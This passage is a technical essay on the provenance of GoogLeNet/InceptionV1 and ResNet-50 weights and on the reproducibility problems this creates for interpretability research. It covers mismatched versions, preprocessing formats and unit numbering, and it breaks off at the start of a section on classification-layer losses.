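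Users who wanted to continue training the network had further trouble. Vighnesh (2016), in *Retraining variables from inception5h model*, started from inception5h, accepted a checkpoint of Inception-v3 instead, and suggested that Google list all its downloadable models on one page. The substitute worked well for his purpose but would have been useless for studying particular units in inception5h.

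Most interpretability researchers encountered the network through *Lucid*, a library of visualization tools. The published notebooks load Lucid's version, InceptionV1, which shares layer names with inception5h. Pedersen's printout shows a layer called conv2d2 with 192 channels, and the Circuits researchers use that name for the third layer, which has 192 channels in the paper's table. Lucid's name for the final category scores, softmax2_pre_activation, also fits the paper's diagram, which labels its three classifiers softmax0, softmax1 and softmax2. These matches make it likely that both files come from Google's original code, but they don't establish that the weights are the same, because two training runs with the same code would produce the same names.

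Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists a 2020 conversion of old TensorFlow models to PyTorch with the tags "inception5h" and "inceptionv1". The tags may refer to the same network or to two different ones. Anyone who still has both original files could check in a few minutes by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

The GitHub description links one file to the paper, and Harp's answer links inception5h to the name Inception V1. The link between inception5h and Lucid's network is inferred from matching names, and no public source seems to link any of the files to one of the seven competition networks. These gaps don't affect the Circuits findings about individual units, since the researchers worked directly on Lucid's copy. But when they explain a feature by how Google trained the network, they rely on a paper about a group of networks that may not include theirs.

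### The taxonomy of early units

The usual figure of about 10,000 units for InceptionV1 depends on what is counted. The table in the GoogLeNet paper lists 5,808 channels in the twelve main layers and another 1,472 in the small layers that shrink the input before the larger convolutions. A total near 10,000 presumably also includes the category scores and parts of the auxiliary classifiers.

The Circuits researchers began with the first five layers, which they call conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, and sorted all 1,056 units into families. The table in the GoogLeNet paper gives these layers 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 channels, for a total of 1,056. The early layers of the network they studied therefore have the published sizes, however the network was trained.

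The researchers classified each unit by looking at its feature visualization, photographs that activated it, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. They spent only a few minutes on many units, though some later got a whole article. They call the resulting families of units ad hoc. They suspect that some reflect real divisions in the network and describe many others as categories of convenience.

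The second layer shows how this kind of analysis works. Many first-layer units are Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to an edge at a particular angle. Such a unit might respond when the left side of the edge is dark but output zero when the right side is dark, because the network replaces negative sums with zero. The first layer usually also contains the same filter with all its signs reversed. If the first filter's sum is *x*, the two units output max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and adding them gives |*x*|, which is large for either kind of edge. The researchers found second-layer units that do roughly this with several filters at similar angles, and named them complex Gabor detectors after the complex cells in the visual cortex. The second layer only combines channels at the same position, so each connection is a single weight and a reader can check the account directly.

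About a quarter of the units in the third layer detect lines, and others detect tiny curves and corners. In mixed3a, one unit detects the absence of colour. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it stays active only if they are inactive. In mixed3b, boundary detectors combine several cues for where one object ends and another begins, such as a change from coarse to fine texture. Other units in that layer detect fur that parts in a particular direction. The researchers think these units are probably specific to a dataset with so many dogs.

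Szegedy and colleagues found it useful to distort the colours of training photographs, but they do not say which of their networks they trained this way. Researchers therefore can't check how this training could have affected colour-sensitive units. Claims about those units remain uncertain, as they do for Berkeley's AlexNets, which were trained without relighting.

An automatic method of labelling units gives the same answer every time, which human judgment may not, but the answer can be wrong if the right concept is not on the method's list. The researchers compared their families with the labels from Net Dissect, which matches units to concepts marked in a set of photographs. In mixed3b, they found many units that looked like familiar curve, boundary or eye detectors but had labels for objects with which they were only weakly correlated. For example, Net Dissect matched unit 372 to cats,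 but the unit seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

The researchers made their own judgments fairly easy to check. They published the families as data files, and a reader can click on any unit to see the 50 units it connects to most strongly in the layer before and the 50 in the layer after. This makes it harder for the researchers to show only the connections that fit their interpretation. A second group could sort the same 1,056 units without seeing the published families, then count how often the two groups agree on whether a pair of units belongs together. Low agreement would show that the boundaries between families depend on who draws them, even when the weights are the same.

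The researchers also report that similar families recur in other networks, including in layers after the first, which surprised them.

### The messy first layer

The first layers of all the vision networks the Circuits researchers had looked at consist mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour meets another. InceptionV1 is the only one whose first-layer filters are not clean examples of either kind, and the researchers call these filters "messy".

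They say "We have no way of knowing" but think this is probably because the gradient did not reach the early layers very well during training. They note that InceptionV1 is older than batch normalization and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, both of which make deep networks easier to train. They also compare it with the InceptionV1 in TF-Slim. *Improving Inception and Image Classification in TensorFlow* (Alemi, 2016) describes TF-Slim as a TensorFlow library that came with model definitions and checkpoints. Its default settings for Inception networks add batch normalization after each convolution.

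The guess is plausible. If the first layer receives only weak gradients, its weights change little during training, so traces of their random initial values can remain and look like noise on top of the learned pattern. GoogLeNet's designers added the auxiliary classifiers because they were also concerned about weak gradients. Those classifiers turned out to matter little for accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide to how noisy the first-layer weights are, so this evidence is inconclusive.

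Even if TF-Slim's filters are much cleaner, comparing the two networks cannot isolate the cause. TF-Slim's network comes from a different training run, and batch normalization is unlikely to be the only difference. Google's original run also had asynchronous updates, changing crops and averaged weights. Any of these, or an unlucky set of initial weights, might have affected the filters.

The paper's table suggests another possibility, that the first layer was factored. An ordinary first layer with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and three colours has 9,408 weights and needs about 118 million multiplications per image, but the table lists only about 2,700 weights and 34 million operations. Those figures fit a layer that first applies eight patterns to each colour separately and then mixes the 24 results into 64 channels. It would have 1,176 + 1,536 = 2,712 weights, and using each of them at 112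 by 112 positions takes 34 million multiplications. Szegedy and colleagues don't mention a factored layer, and the table may contain a mistake. But if the released filters came from one, the red parts of all 64 filters would be mixtures of the same eight patterns, and the green and blue parts would each be mixtures of their own eight. This could make it harder for the filters to form clean stripes at many angles and widths. Anyone with the file can test for a factored layer without training anything, by checking whether eight patterns are enough to reconstruct the red parts of all 64 filters.

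Testing the guess about gradients requires retraining. A group could train GoogLeNet with and without batch normalization from the same set of, say, five seeds, keeping the images, crops, optimizer and length of training the same. During each run it would record the size of the first layer's gradients relative to that layer's weights. Afterwards it would fit an ideal Gabor or colour-contrast pattern to each filter and measure how much the fit leaves unexplained. If batch normalization made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five runs without it had messier filters than all five runs with it.

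Batch normalization changes much more than the gradients in the first layer, so the group should also test the effect of those gradients more directly. It could train the network without batch normalization but take larger steps in the first layer only. If weak gradients are the cause, the filters should become cleaner, and removing the auxiliary classifiers should make them messier. The group could also continue the original recipe for much longer, because filters that are merely undertrained should slowly improve. If none of these changes had the predicted effect, the group would have good reason to look at the asynchronous updates or the first layer's design instead.

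Even a clear result would only show that weak gradients can produce messy filters in this architecture. Confirming that they did so in Google's run would require its training logs or intermediate checkpoints, because the final weights don't record the gradients that produced them.

### Rerunning the published notebooks

The weights in a file don't change with age, but using them requires working software. The Circuits researchers and their predecessors published many analyses as notebooks, documents that mix text with code a reader can run in a browser. The notebooks use Lucid, which works with TensorFlow 1 but not TensorFlow 2. The workaround in Lucid's readme for Colab, Google's service for running notebooks, is to add a line that selects TensorFlow 1, which works only as long as Colab offers that version.

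Lucid's installer does not specify a version of TensorFlow, because TensorFlow came in separate packages for computers with and without graphics processors, and requiring either one could conflict with what a user already had. The developers recommended using whichever version was already installed, but today that will usually be one that Lucid can't run on. They described Lucid as research code that volunteers maintained without promising much support. According to Ecosyste.ms, the project began in January 2018, was last changed in February 2023 and is now archived with 85 open issues.

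The notebooks also install different versions of Lucid, including 0.0.5, 0.2.3, 0.3, and any version from 0.3.6 on. Some contain Python 2 commands that fail in Python 3. In a notebook for reproducing a map of InceptionV1's activations on a million photographs, the code for loading the photographs is disabled, so users have to download ImageNet and write that part themselves. The notebook picks one random position in each photograph, so even users who do this will get a somewhat different map.

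A student team at Northwestern University tried to reproduce *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an earlier study of the same network by Olah and colleagues, and to turn its notebooks into reusable code. The team rated the study as highly reproducible, mainly because it was clearly written and its notebooks ran easily in Colab. Running the code on their own computers was harder. They used Lucid 0.3.8 with TensorFlow 1.15 on Python 3.7, because their package manager did not offer a suitable release of Python 3.6, for which Lucid was written. They also had to install security certificates by hand and clear a cache when one package caused an error. They noted that some of the original code was not public. These problems don't concern the science, but each takes time, and together they can put off someone who only wants to check one unit.

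Developers with no connection to the original team have adapted Lucid for PyTorch as *torch lucent*, which comes with its own pretrained InceptionV1. Its introductory example visualizes unit 476 of mixed4a, using the same kind of label as the Circuits studies. Lucent's *Notebook Library* contains Lucid notebooks that Lim Swee Kiat adapted and the developers tested with the new code. A Lucent picture that matches the published one is better evidence than a matching rerun of the old notebook, because a mistake in Lucid's code is less likely to affect both pictures. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since the cause could be the converted weights, the image-generating code or its settings. Comparing the two networks' activations on the same photographs would show whether the weights are the cause.

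TensorFlow's current DeepDream tutorial uses InceptionV3 instead of the old GoogLeNet file. It describes InceptionV3 as similar to the original model and tells readers to adjust the layer names if they choose another network. InceptionV3 works well for making dreamlike pictures, but it is the wrong network for checking what unit 447 of module 4c does, and the tutorial will run without an error to alert the reader.

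## Different networks distributed under the name GoogLeNet

Several trained networks are called GoogLeNet or Inception V1, and most of them are not the one in the Circuits studies. The table compares the network in Google's 2014 paper with three common alternatives: the GoogLeNet that Berkeley bundled with Caffe, the Inception V1 in Google's TF-Slim library, and the googlenet in torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch framework. Most of the figures for the Caffe and TF-Slim networks come from the *googlenet-v1* and *googlenet-v1-tf* documentation pages of OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained networks. Parameters are all the numbers learned in training, including weights and biases. A kernel is the grid of weights that a unit applies at each position.

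| | Google's 2014 paper | Caffe's BVLC GoogLeNet | TF-Slim's Inception V1 | torchvision's googlenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | Google, using DistBelief | Berkeley | Google, in a later run | Converted, almost certainly from TF-Slim |
| Normalization | Local response | Local response | Batch | Batch |
| Kernel in the third branch | 5×5 | 5×5 | 3×3 | 3×3 |
| Input | Red-green-blue, zero mean | Blue-green-red, minus 104, 117 and 123 | Red-green-blue, −1 to 1 | Red-green-blue, divided by 255, then standardized |
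| Parameters | 6,998,552 (arithmetic) | 6.999 million | 6.619 million | 6,624,904 |
| Top-1 accuracy | Not reported | 68.7% or 68.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Top-5 accuracy | 89.9% | 88.9% or 89.1% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

All four networks have nine Inception modules, and corresponding branches have the same number of channels in each network. Any unit number that exists in one network therefore exists in the others, so a researcher who looks it up in the wrong network gets no error message.

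### Berkeley's GoogLeNet

Sergio Guadarrama trained the GoogLeNet that comes with Caffe. It is usually called BVLC GoogLeNet, after the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center. In its readme, the developers call the network a replication of Google's and thank Christian Szegedy for his help. CK (2017), an archived portal for research software, holds a copy of the readme. Caffe lists the network as trained "almost exactly as described" in the paper.

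The readme lists four departures. Guadarrama left out relighting, as Donahue and Shelhamer had for Berkeley's AlexNets. He also left out random changes of scale and aspect ratio, initialized the weights with the "xavier" method, and used a faster training schedule.

The missing changes of scale probably matter most for interpretability. BVLC GoogLeNet takes crops of 224 by 224 pixels. If Guadarrama cut them from 256-by-256 images, as was done for CaffeNet, every crop covered 77% of the picture, whereas the crops recommended in the GoogLeNet paper can cover as little as 8%. His network was therefore trained on far fewer close-ups than one trained by the recommended method, so findings about the size of objects could easily differ between the two.

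The faster schedule took 60 passes through the images instead of 250. At the readme's speed of about 1.7 seconds per 128 images on a K40c, 60 passes take roughly 12 days and 250 take 49. The figure of 250 may indicate how long Google trained, because Szegedy advised on the replication, but the readme doesn't attribute it to Google. After 250 passes, the paper's schedule would have reduced the step size to about 28% of its starting value.

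The readme also gives two sets of accuracies for what appears to be one file. The text gives 68.7% top-1 and 88.9% top-5, while a sample of test output further down shows 68.93% and 89.14%. OpenVINO lists 68.928% and 89.144%, which agrees with the sample. A reader who sees 68.7% in one paper and 68.9% in another might wrongly conclude that the papers used different weights.

Caffe's collection contains other GoogLeNets. According to Caffe's *Model Zoo*, a Princeton group trained one on a single graphics processor, using the group's own initialization method. MIT's Places205-GoogLeNet was trained to recognize scenes instead of the ImageNet categories, and Google used it for DeepDream pictures. Another contributor fine-tuned an ImageNet GoogLeNet to distinguish 431 car models, so a car detector in that network would be weak evidence about ImageNet training.

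### Where torchvision's weights come from

PyTorch users had trouble getting any GoogLeNet at first. In *Where is pretrained GoogLeNet model*, a forum user asked for one to compare fairly with published work. Soumith, presumably PyTorch's co-creator Soumith Chintala, replied that he had tried a couple of years earlier and that "we could never reproduce original googlenet". The user noted that other researchers had used Berkeley's version, which was only "somewhat close" to the paper's results.

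Torchvision later added a pretrained googlenet, whose weights don't fit the network in the original paper. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*, batch normalization follows every convolution, and the third branch of each module has a 3-by-3 kernel where the paper has a 5-by-5 one. Yet according to the documentation, PyTorch's *googlenet*, the weights "are ported from the original paper".

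To apply batch normalization, the training program computes, for every channel, the mean μ and the variance σ² of the outputs over all images and positions in the current batch. It then replaces each output *x* with

γ(*x* − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where training sets the scale γ and the shift β, and ε is a small constant, 0.001 in torchvision, that prevents division by zero. After training, the network uses fixed values of μ and σ² saved during the run, so its response to a photograph no longer depends on the other photographs in the batch. The 2014 network instead used local response normalization, the kind found in AlexNet.

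A comment in the source code calls the 3-by-3 kernel "a known bug" and refers to issue 906 on the project's GitHub page, where users had reported it. The developers have left it in place. If they changed the kernel to 5 by 5, the released weights would no longer fit, and they would have to train a new network. They could pad the existing kernels with zeros to make them 5 by 5, but the network would compute the same thing.

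The 3-by-3 kernel in the third branch is a mistake only in comparison with the paper, because TensorFlow's (2016) code for TF-Slim's Inception V1 already has it. The last max-pooling step covers 2 by 2 positions in both TF-Slim and torchvision, but 3 by 3 in the paper. TF-Slim's code has no auxiliary classifiers, and PyTorch warns that the ones in its pretrained googlenet are untrained. Torchvision's pretrained network also converts its input to the range from −1 to 1, which TF-Slim uses. The published accuracies of the two versions differ by only 0.03 points (top-1) and 0.08 points (top-5), about what a small difference in resizing could produce.

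Vo (2019) asked on the PyTorch forum why the new googlenet had batch normalization, and mentioned that its file described the model as ported from TensorFlow. The current file does not mention TensorFlow. The combined evidence makes it very likely that torchvision distributes converted TF-Slim weights. If so, a researcher who finds the same feature in TF-Slim's network and torchvision's has reproduced the finding but not replicated it.

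Other Inception networks have similar problems. A reply in *Pretrained inception_v3 not matched with research paper* explains that torchvision's Inception v3 is based on the TensorFlow code, not the paper. Kornblith (2019) notes that TF-Slim's "Inception v2" matches the network in the original batch normalization paper, not the one Szegedy and colleagues later called Inception v2.

The smaller kernel limits which circuits can form. In module 4c, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the input, so a 5-by-5 kernel combines positions across 80 pixels and a 3-by-3 kernel across 48. If OpenAI's car detector, unit 447, belongs to the 5-by-5 branch, a unit in the same place in torchvision's network could still learn to detect cars, but not with the same grid of weights. It would have to rely more on earlier units that already combine parts of the car.

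Batch normalization also complicates tracing how a unit depends on the previous module. The larger kernels in each module follow a 1-by-1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues' *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) multiplies the weights of the two layers to show this dependence. In torchvision's network, the product must also include a factor γ/√(σ² + ε) that differs for each reduced channel. Omitting these factors can change which earlier unit appears to matter more. Suppose two units reach a detector through different reduced channels, and the products of their weights are 1 and 0.5. If the factors are 0.1 and 2, the true products are 0.1 and 1, so the second unit matters ten times as much as the first.

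### Identifying a layout by counting parameters

The number of parameters provides a quick check on a network's layout. Szegedy and colleagues list the layer sizes in a table, and the counts below are arithmetic from those sizes. Module 3a, for example, receives 192 channels:

- The 1-by-1 branch has 192 × 64 = 12,288 weights.
- The 3-by-3 branch has 192 × 96 = 18,432 weights in its reduction and 9 × 96 × 128 = 110,592 in its main layer.
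- The 5-by-5 branch has 192 × 16 = 3,072 and 25 × 16 × 32 = 12,800.
- The pooling branch has 192 × 32 = 6,144.

Adding one bias for each of the 368 channels gives 163,696 parameters. The same method gives 5,849,136 parameters for the nine modules, 124,416 for the layers before them, and 1,025,000 for the final classifier. The total is 6,998,552, which rounds to the 6.999 million that OpenVINO lists for BVLC GoogLeNet.

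Torchvision's layout changes this total in two ways. A 3-by-3 kernel has 16 fewer weights than a 5-by-5 kernel for every pair of input and output channels. The nine affected layers have 23,808 such pairs, so the network loses 380,928 weights. Batch normalization makes the biases unnecessary but adds a γ and a β for each channel. There are 7,280 channels in the convolutional layers, for a net gain of 7,280 parameters. The result is

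6,998,552 − 380,928 + 7,280 = 6,624,904

which is exactly the number that PyTorch publishes.

TF-Slim's network has 1,001 outputs, one more than the number of ImageNet categories, which adds 1,025 parameters to the final classifier. With 3-by-3 kernels and one added constant per channel, the total is 6,618,649 parameters, matching OpenVINO's 6.619 million. This suggests that TF-Slim uses β but not γ, although OpenVINO may have merged γ into the weights before counting. If TF-Slim did leave γ out, a conversion to torchvision's format would presumably set all 7,280 values of γ to 1, which anyone can check by opening the torchvision file. The extra output could also shift the category numbers by one, so researchers comparing the two networks should match categories by name.

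The parameter column in Google's table is less useful for this purpose. Its entries add up to about 6.8 million, and some don't match the layer sizes beside them. For example, the column lists 463,000 parameters for module 4c, while the layer sizes give about 510,000.

The parameter count of Berkeley's network is also relevant to the messy first-layer filters in Lucid's InceptionV1. BVLC GoogLeNet has 6.999 million parameters, while a network with the factored first layer that Google's table seems to describe would have about 6.992 million, so BVLC GoogLeNet almost certainly has an ordinary first layer. It also lacks batch normalization. If its filters are clean, lacking batch normalization can't be enough to make filters messy. In that case, the "xavier" method might be part of the reason, since it adjusts the spread of each layer's initial weights to the number of inputs, which helps gradients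 reach the early layers. Checking the filters requires only the released file, so it would be sensible to do this before retraining anything.

A matching parameter count shows only that a network probably has the expected layout. It doesn't reveal the change in the last pooling step, because pooling has no parameters, or retraining, because a retrained network has the same number of parameters as the original.

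### The same photograph in two input formats

Two pixels with red values of 200 and 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, have values of 77 and −23 in Caffe's format, which subtracts 123 from red values. In torchvision's format, which divides by 255, subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229, they have values of about 1.31 and −0.41. The difference between the pixels is therefore about 58 times as large in Caffe's format (100) as in torchvision's (1.71). The ratios for green and blue are nearly the same. This example assumes that the researcher has already accounted for the formats' opposite colour orders.

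If BVLC GoogLeNet is given an image in torchvision's format, some first-layer units stop responding, while others respond almost equally to everything. This happens because the weighted sum of the pixels becomes about 58 times smaller, while each unit's bias stays the same. Suppose an edge normally produces a sum of 300 in a unit that detects edges. If the unit's bias is −20, it normally outputs 280. With the wrong format, the sum is about 5, so adding the bias gives a negative number and the unit outputs zero. A unit with the same weights and a bias of +20 would output about 25 instead of 320, and 20 of that 25 would be there without an edge.

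Local response normalization divides each output by a quantity that depends on the squares of nearby outputs. If the outputs are 58 times smaller, their squares are about 3,400 times smaller, and the normalization has almost no effect, so multiplying the final activations by 58 would not recover the correct ones.

The opposite mistake gives torchvision's network values that are about 58 times too large. Batch normalization doesn't correct this, because a trained network divides by the σ saved during training rather than one computed from the current batch. An output that should be two standard deviations above the channel's average could end up more than a hundred above it. If the researcher accidentally leaves the network in training mode, batch normalization uses the current batch, which hides much of the error in scale. But then the activations for one photograph depend on the other photographs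 in the batch.

Torchvision can also cause an error that is harder to notice. When PyTorch loads the pretrained googlenet in the normal way, it switches on a step that converts the standardized values to TF-Slim's range. A red value of 200 goes in as 1.31 and reaches the first layer as 0.57. The step is off by default in a network created without pretrained weights, so someone who creates one and then loads the weights file by hand will pass 1.31 to the first layer. The input is then about 2.2 times too strong, but the network may still classify many photographs correctly.

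Yoann (2015) noted in *bvlc_googlenet preprocessing parameters* that BVLC GoogLeNet came without explicit input settings, and assumed that CaffeNet's would work. Another user tried them on a fine-tuned copy and got results that didn't match the test accuracy from training, because the user had renamed a layer in only one of two definition files. Once the names matched, CaffeNet's settings worked.

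In feature visualization, there is usually no correct label to reveal that a network was given the wrong range of pixel values. The guide to importing models into Lucid identifies this error as the most common cause of feature visualization bugs. The code runs normally but produces incorrect pictures. If a network expects values from −117 to 138, one of the ranges in the guide, and the program supplies values from 0 to 1, even the strongest contrast the program can draw has almost no effect on the network. A researcher might conclude that the unit being visualized has no clear feature.

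### Unit numbers in different copies

The four top-5 accuracies in the table lie within about one percentage point, even though they come from at least three separate training runs. The two figures for Berkeley's network differ from each other by more than TF-Slim's figure differs from torchvision's. Checking accuracy can therefore rule out a damaged file or badly wrong preprocessing, but it can't establish which GoogLeNet a file contains.

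A researcher who looks up a unit by number is even less likely to notice a mistake. TF-Slim's layer names are one letter ahead of the paper's within each group of modules, because TF-Slim uses "a" for the pooling step that comes before them. The paper's module 4c is therefore TF-Slim's Mixed_4d, and the paper's module 4b is Mixed_4c. Both modules have 512 channels, and in both, unit 447 (counting from zero) is the last unit of the third branch. OpenAI's car detector is unit 447 of module 4c, so a researcher looking for it in Mixed_4c would find a unit in the same position but in the wrong module. Choosing the right module wouldn't help much, since TF-Slim's weights come from a separate training run.

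A Lucid notebook labels unit 476 of mixed4a "art", and the introductory example for *torch lucent* uses the same unit. The package's layer names match Lucid's, which suggests that its developers converted Lucid's weights, though the package description doesn't give their source. *First steps in Lucent*, a tutorial for a modified version of Lucent, instead loads torchvision's googlenet, calls it "the InceptionV1 model (also known as GoogLeNet)", and visualizes unit 476 of inception4a. The layer and number correspond to those of the "art" unit, and both units belong to the pooling branch, but the networks come from different training runs. A student who sees little resemblance between this picture and Lucid's might blame the visualization settings.

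ProGamerGov's *neural-dream* (2020), a DeepDream program for PyTorch, handles this better. It has separate model files for BVLC GoogLeNet and inception5h, and users can specify whether a network needs Caffe, PyTorch or Keras preprocessing. Users still need to check which layer a channel number refers to. One of the program's examples selects channel 119 of inception_4d_3x3_reduce, an intermediate layer within a single branch. Lucid's numbers for mixed4d count the channels of the module's joined output, so its unit 119 is a different unit even if both programs load the same weights.

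Published studies also vary in how precisely they identify their network. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, describe one of their age and gender classifiers as based on the architecture of "BVLC Googlenet". Readers can therefore rule out the TF-Slim layout and know which definition to start from, but they can't tell whether training began from Berkeley's released weights or from random ones. They would need to know this before treating a feature shared with BVLC GoogLeNet as independent evidence.

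## ResNet-50 and its two sets of torchvision weights

Torchvision offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50. PyTorch's developers changed the training recipe between them but kept the same architecture. Each set has 25,557,032 parameters in a 97.8 MB file, so a parameter count can't distinguish them, though it helps to tell one GoogLeNet from another. PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists a top-1 accuracy of 76.13% for the older weights, IMAGENET1K_V1, and 80.858% for the newer ones, IMAGENET1K_V2.

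Torchvision's ResNet-50 differs slightly from the one Kaiming He and colleagues published. Most of the network consists of 16 blocks, each with a shortcut around a main path of three convolutions, over patches of 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 1 by 1 positions. Three of the blocks also halve the layer's height and width by giving one convolution on the main path a stride of 2, so that it computes its output only at every second position in each direction. He's group gave the stride to the first 1-by-1 convolution. That convolution uses only one input position for each output, and the shortcut skips the same positions, so three-quarters of the positions in the block's input have no effect on its output. PyTorch moved the stride to the 3-by-3 convolution, whose patches overlap, so every position affects the output. PyTorch's developers call this variant ResNet V1.5 and say it is more accurate. The weights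 have the same shapes in both versions, so weights trained in one load into the other without an error but produce the wrong activations.

### The V2 training recipe

To train V1, PyTorch's developers ran through the images 90 times in batches of 256, starting with a step size of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 passes. They used only basic augmentation, such as random crops and mirroring. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes how they got from there to V2:

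| Change | Top-1 accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| V1 recipe | 76.130% | |
| Larger batches and a smoother step-size schedule | 76.494% | 0.364 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.806% | 0.312 |
| 600 passes instead of 90 | 78.606% | 1.800 |
| Random erasing | 78.796% | 0.190 |
| Label smoothing | 79.114% | 0.318 |
| Mixup | 79.232% | 0.118 |
| CutMix | 79.510% | 0.278 |
| Weaker weight decay | 80.036% | 0.526 |
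| Smaller training crops | 80.196% | 0.160 |
| Weight averaging | 80.450% | 0.254 |
| Different resizing of test images | 80.674% | 0.224 |
| Repeated augmentation | 80.858% | 0.184 |

Several of these steps alter the training photographs. TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen distortion, such as a rotation or a colour change, at a random strength. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle in about one image in ten. Repeated augmentation trains on several differently altered copies of the same photograph.

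Mixup and CutMix each combine two photographs and their labels. Mixup blends the photographs pixel by pixel and the labels in the same proportions, so a blend of λ dog and 1 − λ car is labelled λ "dog" and 1 − λ "car". With PyTorch's settings, the training program draws λ from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, and one photograph makes up over 90% of the result in about two-thirds of the blends. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into the other and divides the label by area, with every division equally likely under PyTorch's settings. The program chooses between the two methods with equal probability.

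Label smoothing changes only the training targets. Without it, the target is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest, and the network can always reduce its error a little by raising the correct score further above the others. PyTorch's developers took 0.1 from the correct category and spread it evenly over all 1,000 categories, which makes the targets 0.9001 and 0.0001. The error is then lowest when the correct score exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and a larger gap increases the error.

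Weight decay pulls weights slightly towards zero at each step. The developers reduced it to a fifth of its former strength and switched it off for the normalization layers. They also averaged the weights during training, as Google did for GoogLeNet. They updated the average every 32 steps and included the means and variances stored for batch normalization.

Random crops get enlarged, so objects look bigger in training than in testing. To correct this, the developers reduced the training crops from 224 pixels to 176 and kept 224 for testing. Everything in a V2 training crop is therefore about a fifth smaller, in pixels, than it would be at V1's crop size. For this reason alone, units in V2 might respond most strongly to smaller patterns, which would matter to anyone comparing, say, the size of eye detectors in the two networks.

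PyTorch warns that this sequence oversimplifies the search. The 1.8-point gain from longer training is the most misleading figure, since running the old recipe for 600 passes would have gained much less. Longer training helps mostly because the added augmentation keeps the images varied. Most of the figures also come from the best of three runs, so some of the smaller gains may be luck. Changing how test images are resized leaves the weights unchanged, so any gain from it does not come from training.

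The resizing complicates comparisons of attribution maps. V1's preprocessing resizes a photograph to 256 pixels and V2's resizes it to 232, and both then crop to the central 224. For a square photograph, V1 receives 77% of the picture and V2 receives 93%, with objects about 9% smaller in V2's input. If a researcher uses each network's own preprocessing and overlays the maps, a dog's ear won't line up in the two.

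### Other things called V2

IMAGENET1K_V2, the name of torchvision's newer weights, is easy to confuse with ImageNetV2, a separate set of test photographs. *ResNet strikes back* (2021), which presents training recipes for the timm model library, reports accuracy on both ImageNetV2 and the usual validation images. "V2 accuracy" could therefore mean the accuracy of the newer weights or any network's accuracy on ImageNetV2.

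ResNet-V2 is a different architecture. *Multi-Label Classification on Remote-Sensing Images* (2022) explains that its blocks apply normalization and ReLU before each convolution instead of after it, and leave the shortcut path clear. ResNet-V2 also needs different preprocessing. Keras distributes a 50-layer version, in which Montes and colleagues found extra pooling steps on the shortcuts. A reader who sees "ResNet50v2" in a paper has to work out whether it means Keras's architecture or torchvision's weights.

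### Which weights "pretrained" loads

Before torchvision 0.13, `resnet50(pretrained=True)` was the command for loading trained weights, and it loaded V1. Version 0.13 let users choose a set by name. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the old command still loads V1 but is deprecated, with removal announced for version 0.15. `resnet50(weights="DEFAULT")` loads the best available weights, currently V2, and PyTorch warns that this default may change in later versions. Plain `resnet50()` loads no trained weights.

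Two people who each load the standard pretrained network can thus get different weights, depending on whether they learned torchvision before or after the change. Even code that uses the old command, `pretrained=True`, may have loaded V2. PyTorch announced the V2 recipe before version 0.13 was out, so the announcement included a workaround, a line of code that replaces the stored download address and makes `pretrained=True` load V2.

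*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, a 2023 comparison of saliency methods, describes its networks as pretrained ResNet-50 and VGG-16 from the PyTorch model zoo. This description identifies the VGG-16 weights, since torchvision has only one complete set for classification, but it doesn't identify the ResNet-50 weights. The released code may identify them. The publication date can help with older papers. *CutMix* (2019) also describes one of its networks only as PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50, but it appeared two years before V2, so it could not have used those weights. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) names IMAGENET1K_V2 in its description of the experiments.

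The ambiguity can also distort comparisons between networks of different sizes. Torchvision has a V2 for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, but only a V1 for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. If a researcher loads the default weights for all five and finds that maps change between 34 and 50 layers, the change may come from the training recipe instead of the depth.

If a paper reports its network's accuracy, the reader can usually tell V1 from V2, since their accuracies differ by 4.7 points. Timm's ResNet-50s are harder to identify. *ResNet strikes back* gives three training recipes, A1, A2 and A3, which trade accuracy against computing time, and timm has others.

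### Confidence scores

A PyTorch forum user ran both sets of weights on one photograph, with the right preprocessing for each. In *Significant Differences in the Confidence scores across IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2 ResNet50*, the user reported that V1 gave its top category a probability of 99.771% and V2 only 58.404%, and asked what had gone wrong.

The lower confidence is probably not a sign of a fault, because V2's training recipe discourages high confidence. Label smoothing sets a target of about 90% for the correct category. CutMix combines two photographs, and with PyTorch's setting the photograph that fills more of the combined image gets on average only 75% of the label before smoothing. A network can therefore be more accurate but less confident. One photograph can't show how large the difference in confidence usually is, but its direction is consistent with the recipe.

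The difference in confidence affects explanations based on probabilities. When the correct category's score rises slightly relative to all the others, its probability *p* rises in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.0023 at V1's confidence and 0.243 at V2's, about a hundred times as large. A researcher who covers part of this photograph and records the fall in probability could conclude that V2 depends far more on the covered part than V1 does, even if the scores changed equally in both networks.

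### The loss of the classification layer

The clearest evidence that training details change attribution maps comes from an experiment on the last layer alone. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze a trained network, replaced its classification layer, and trained the new layer twice with different losses. The two versions differed only in this layer, which holds 8% of the parameters in a ResNet-50.

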